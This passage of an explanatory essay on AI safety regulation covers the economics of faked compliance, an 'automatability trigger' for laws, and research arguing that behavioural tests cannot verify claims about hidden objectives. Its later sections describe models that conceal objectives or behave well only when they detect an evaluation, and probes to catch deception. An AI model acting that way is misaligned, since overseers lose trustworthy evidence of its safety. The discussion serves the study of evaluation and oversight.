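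They expect smaller savings where a rule requires people, physical work or the passage of time. An AI agent cannot guard the door of a data centre or shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a developer distributes a model's weights.

The earlier comparison between real work and paperwork shows why both views can be right. In that comparison, the safety work cost $19 million and being detected cost $100 million, so a shell was cheaper as long as the chance of detection stayed below 19%. If AI agents cut the cost of the work to $7 million, a shell would be cheaper only if that chance were below 7%, and more companies would find it worthwhile to do the work.

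Cheaper paperwork saves Alder and Birch the same amount, so Birch still gains $19 million by leaving the work undone. If officials can also no longer spot Birch's invented records and the chance of detection falls from 5% to 2%, Birch's expected loss falls from $5 million to $2 million.

AI systems can already write a convincing report, but much of the testing for severe risks still needs human experts. For several years, compliance documents may well cost almost nothing to produce while real safety work remains expensive, which would make nominal compliance unusually attractive.

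O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger" that would partly prevent this. A legislature would pass a safety law now, but the law would take effect only once an AI tool could do most of the compliance work cheaply. In their example, a bill restricts the export of models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It comes into force a month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that a tool can identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%.

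Under such a law, companies would have no duty to comply, and so no compliance to fake, until the real work had become affordable. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the law may come too late if dangerous models arrive before the tool that can identify them. They also note that somebody could misuse the tool as a guide for training a dangerous model.

When dangerous models are rare, even a tool with a 1% error rate can be wrong in a large share of its flags. If the bill covered 10 of 1,000 models, the tool would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 10 more, so about half of its flags would be mistakes. The proposal requires the tool to produce a summary for human review, which should catch some of these mistakes.

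O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that a company that properly uses an approved tool might face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied. It would lose this protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information. That condition is essential but hard to enforce. Birch could run the tool on an older, safer model and receive an accurate report about the wrong system. To detect this, a regulator would have to check the tool's inputs, ideally by rerunning it on a stored copy of the model that Birch released. Since the tool is designed to be cheap, such checks could become routine, which would be a major benefit of automation.

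Automation will also change what the seven indicators mean. A developer whose AI agents do nearly all of its testing may have two safety employees and few records written by people, and would look like a shell to an inspector who counts staff hours. The inspector could judge its work better by its computing power, access to models and reproducible results. Dated records also need more care, because AI systems can easily invent them at the time they are due. A company could prove when it created a file by depositing a digital fingerprint of it with an outsider on the same day, but this wouldn't prove that the contents are true.

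### Safety claims that behavioural tests cannot verify

Reproducible results are the hardest of the seven indicators to dismiss, but they too have a limit. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that even an excellent test of a model's behaviour cannot support some of the claims regulators want to rely on. Such a test records a model's responses to tasks or questions, so a model that conceals an objective during the test will leave the same record as a model without that objective.

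Behavioural tests are enough for many purposes. An evaluator who watches a model break into a test computer knows that it can do so, and tests can also measure bias or how well a model copes with unusual inputs. It is harder to show that something is absent, especially deception or a hidden objective. A safety claim is called "fragile", even though it may be true, if independent evaluators cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

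Seth and Sankarapu compared the evidence that laws and policies seem to require with the access that independent evaluators normally have. Of their seven main cases, they judged California's SB 53 to have the most serious gap. This seems too harsh, because the law does not require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. They also write that California dropped an earlier bill's civil penalties, although SB 53 has its own fines. Their broader concern is more persuasive, because readers may well take a published test result as proof of more than it can show.

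A clean behavioural test provides some evidence that a model has no hidden objective, provided that concealment sometimes fails. The argument against such tests is strongest when concealment is perfect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a test would expose it half the time. After a clean test, the chance falls to about 5%. Ten clean tests would reduce it almost to zero if the tests were independent. But a model that can recognise one artificial test can probably recognise the other nine, for much the same reason that two indicators based on one staff list add little to each other.

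Seth and Sankarapu therefore want evaluators to look inside models as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple program trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. They cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. They also describe an exercise in which teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the data.

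Probes have the same problem with rare events as every other indicator. If 10 of 10,000 answers were deceptive, a probe with these error rates would catch nearly all of them but would also flag about 100 honest answers, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. Seth and Sankarapu propose piloting such methods within the voluntary agreements that already give outside evaluators early access to models, but do not claim that the methods are conclusive yet. They also want legal texts to limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry.

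An inspector can use the indicators to show that a safety unit does real work, but not that its conclusions are right. Alder's eight people could pass all seven tests and still miss a model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation. The company can at least report its results accurately by stating which tests it ran, how often those tests expose faults planted by engineers, and what they cannot detect. A regulator could then repeat the exercise with its own planted faults.
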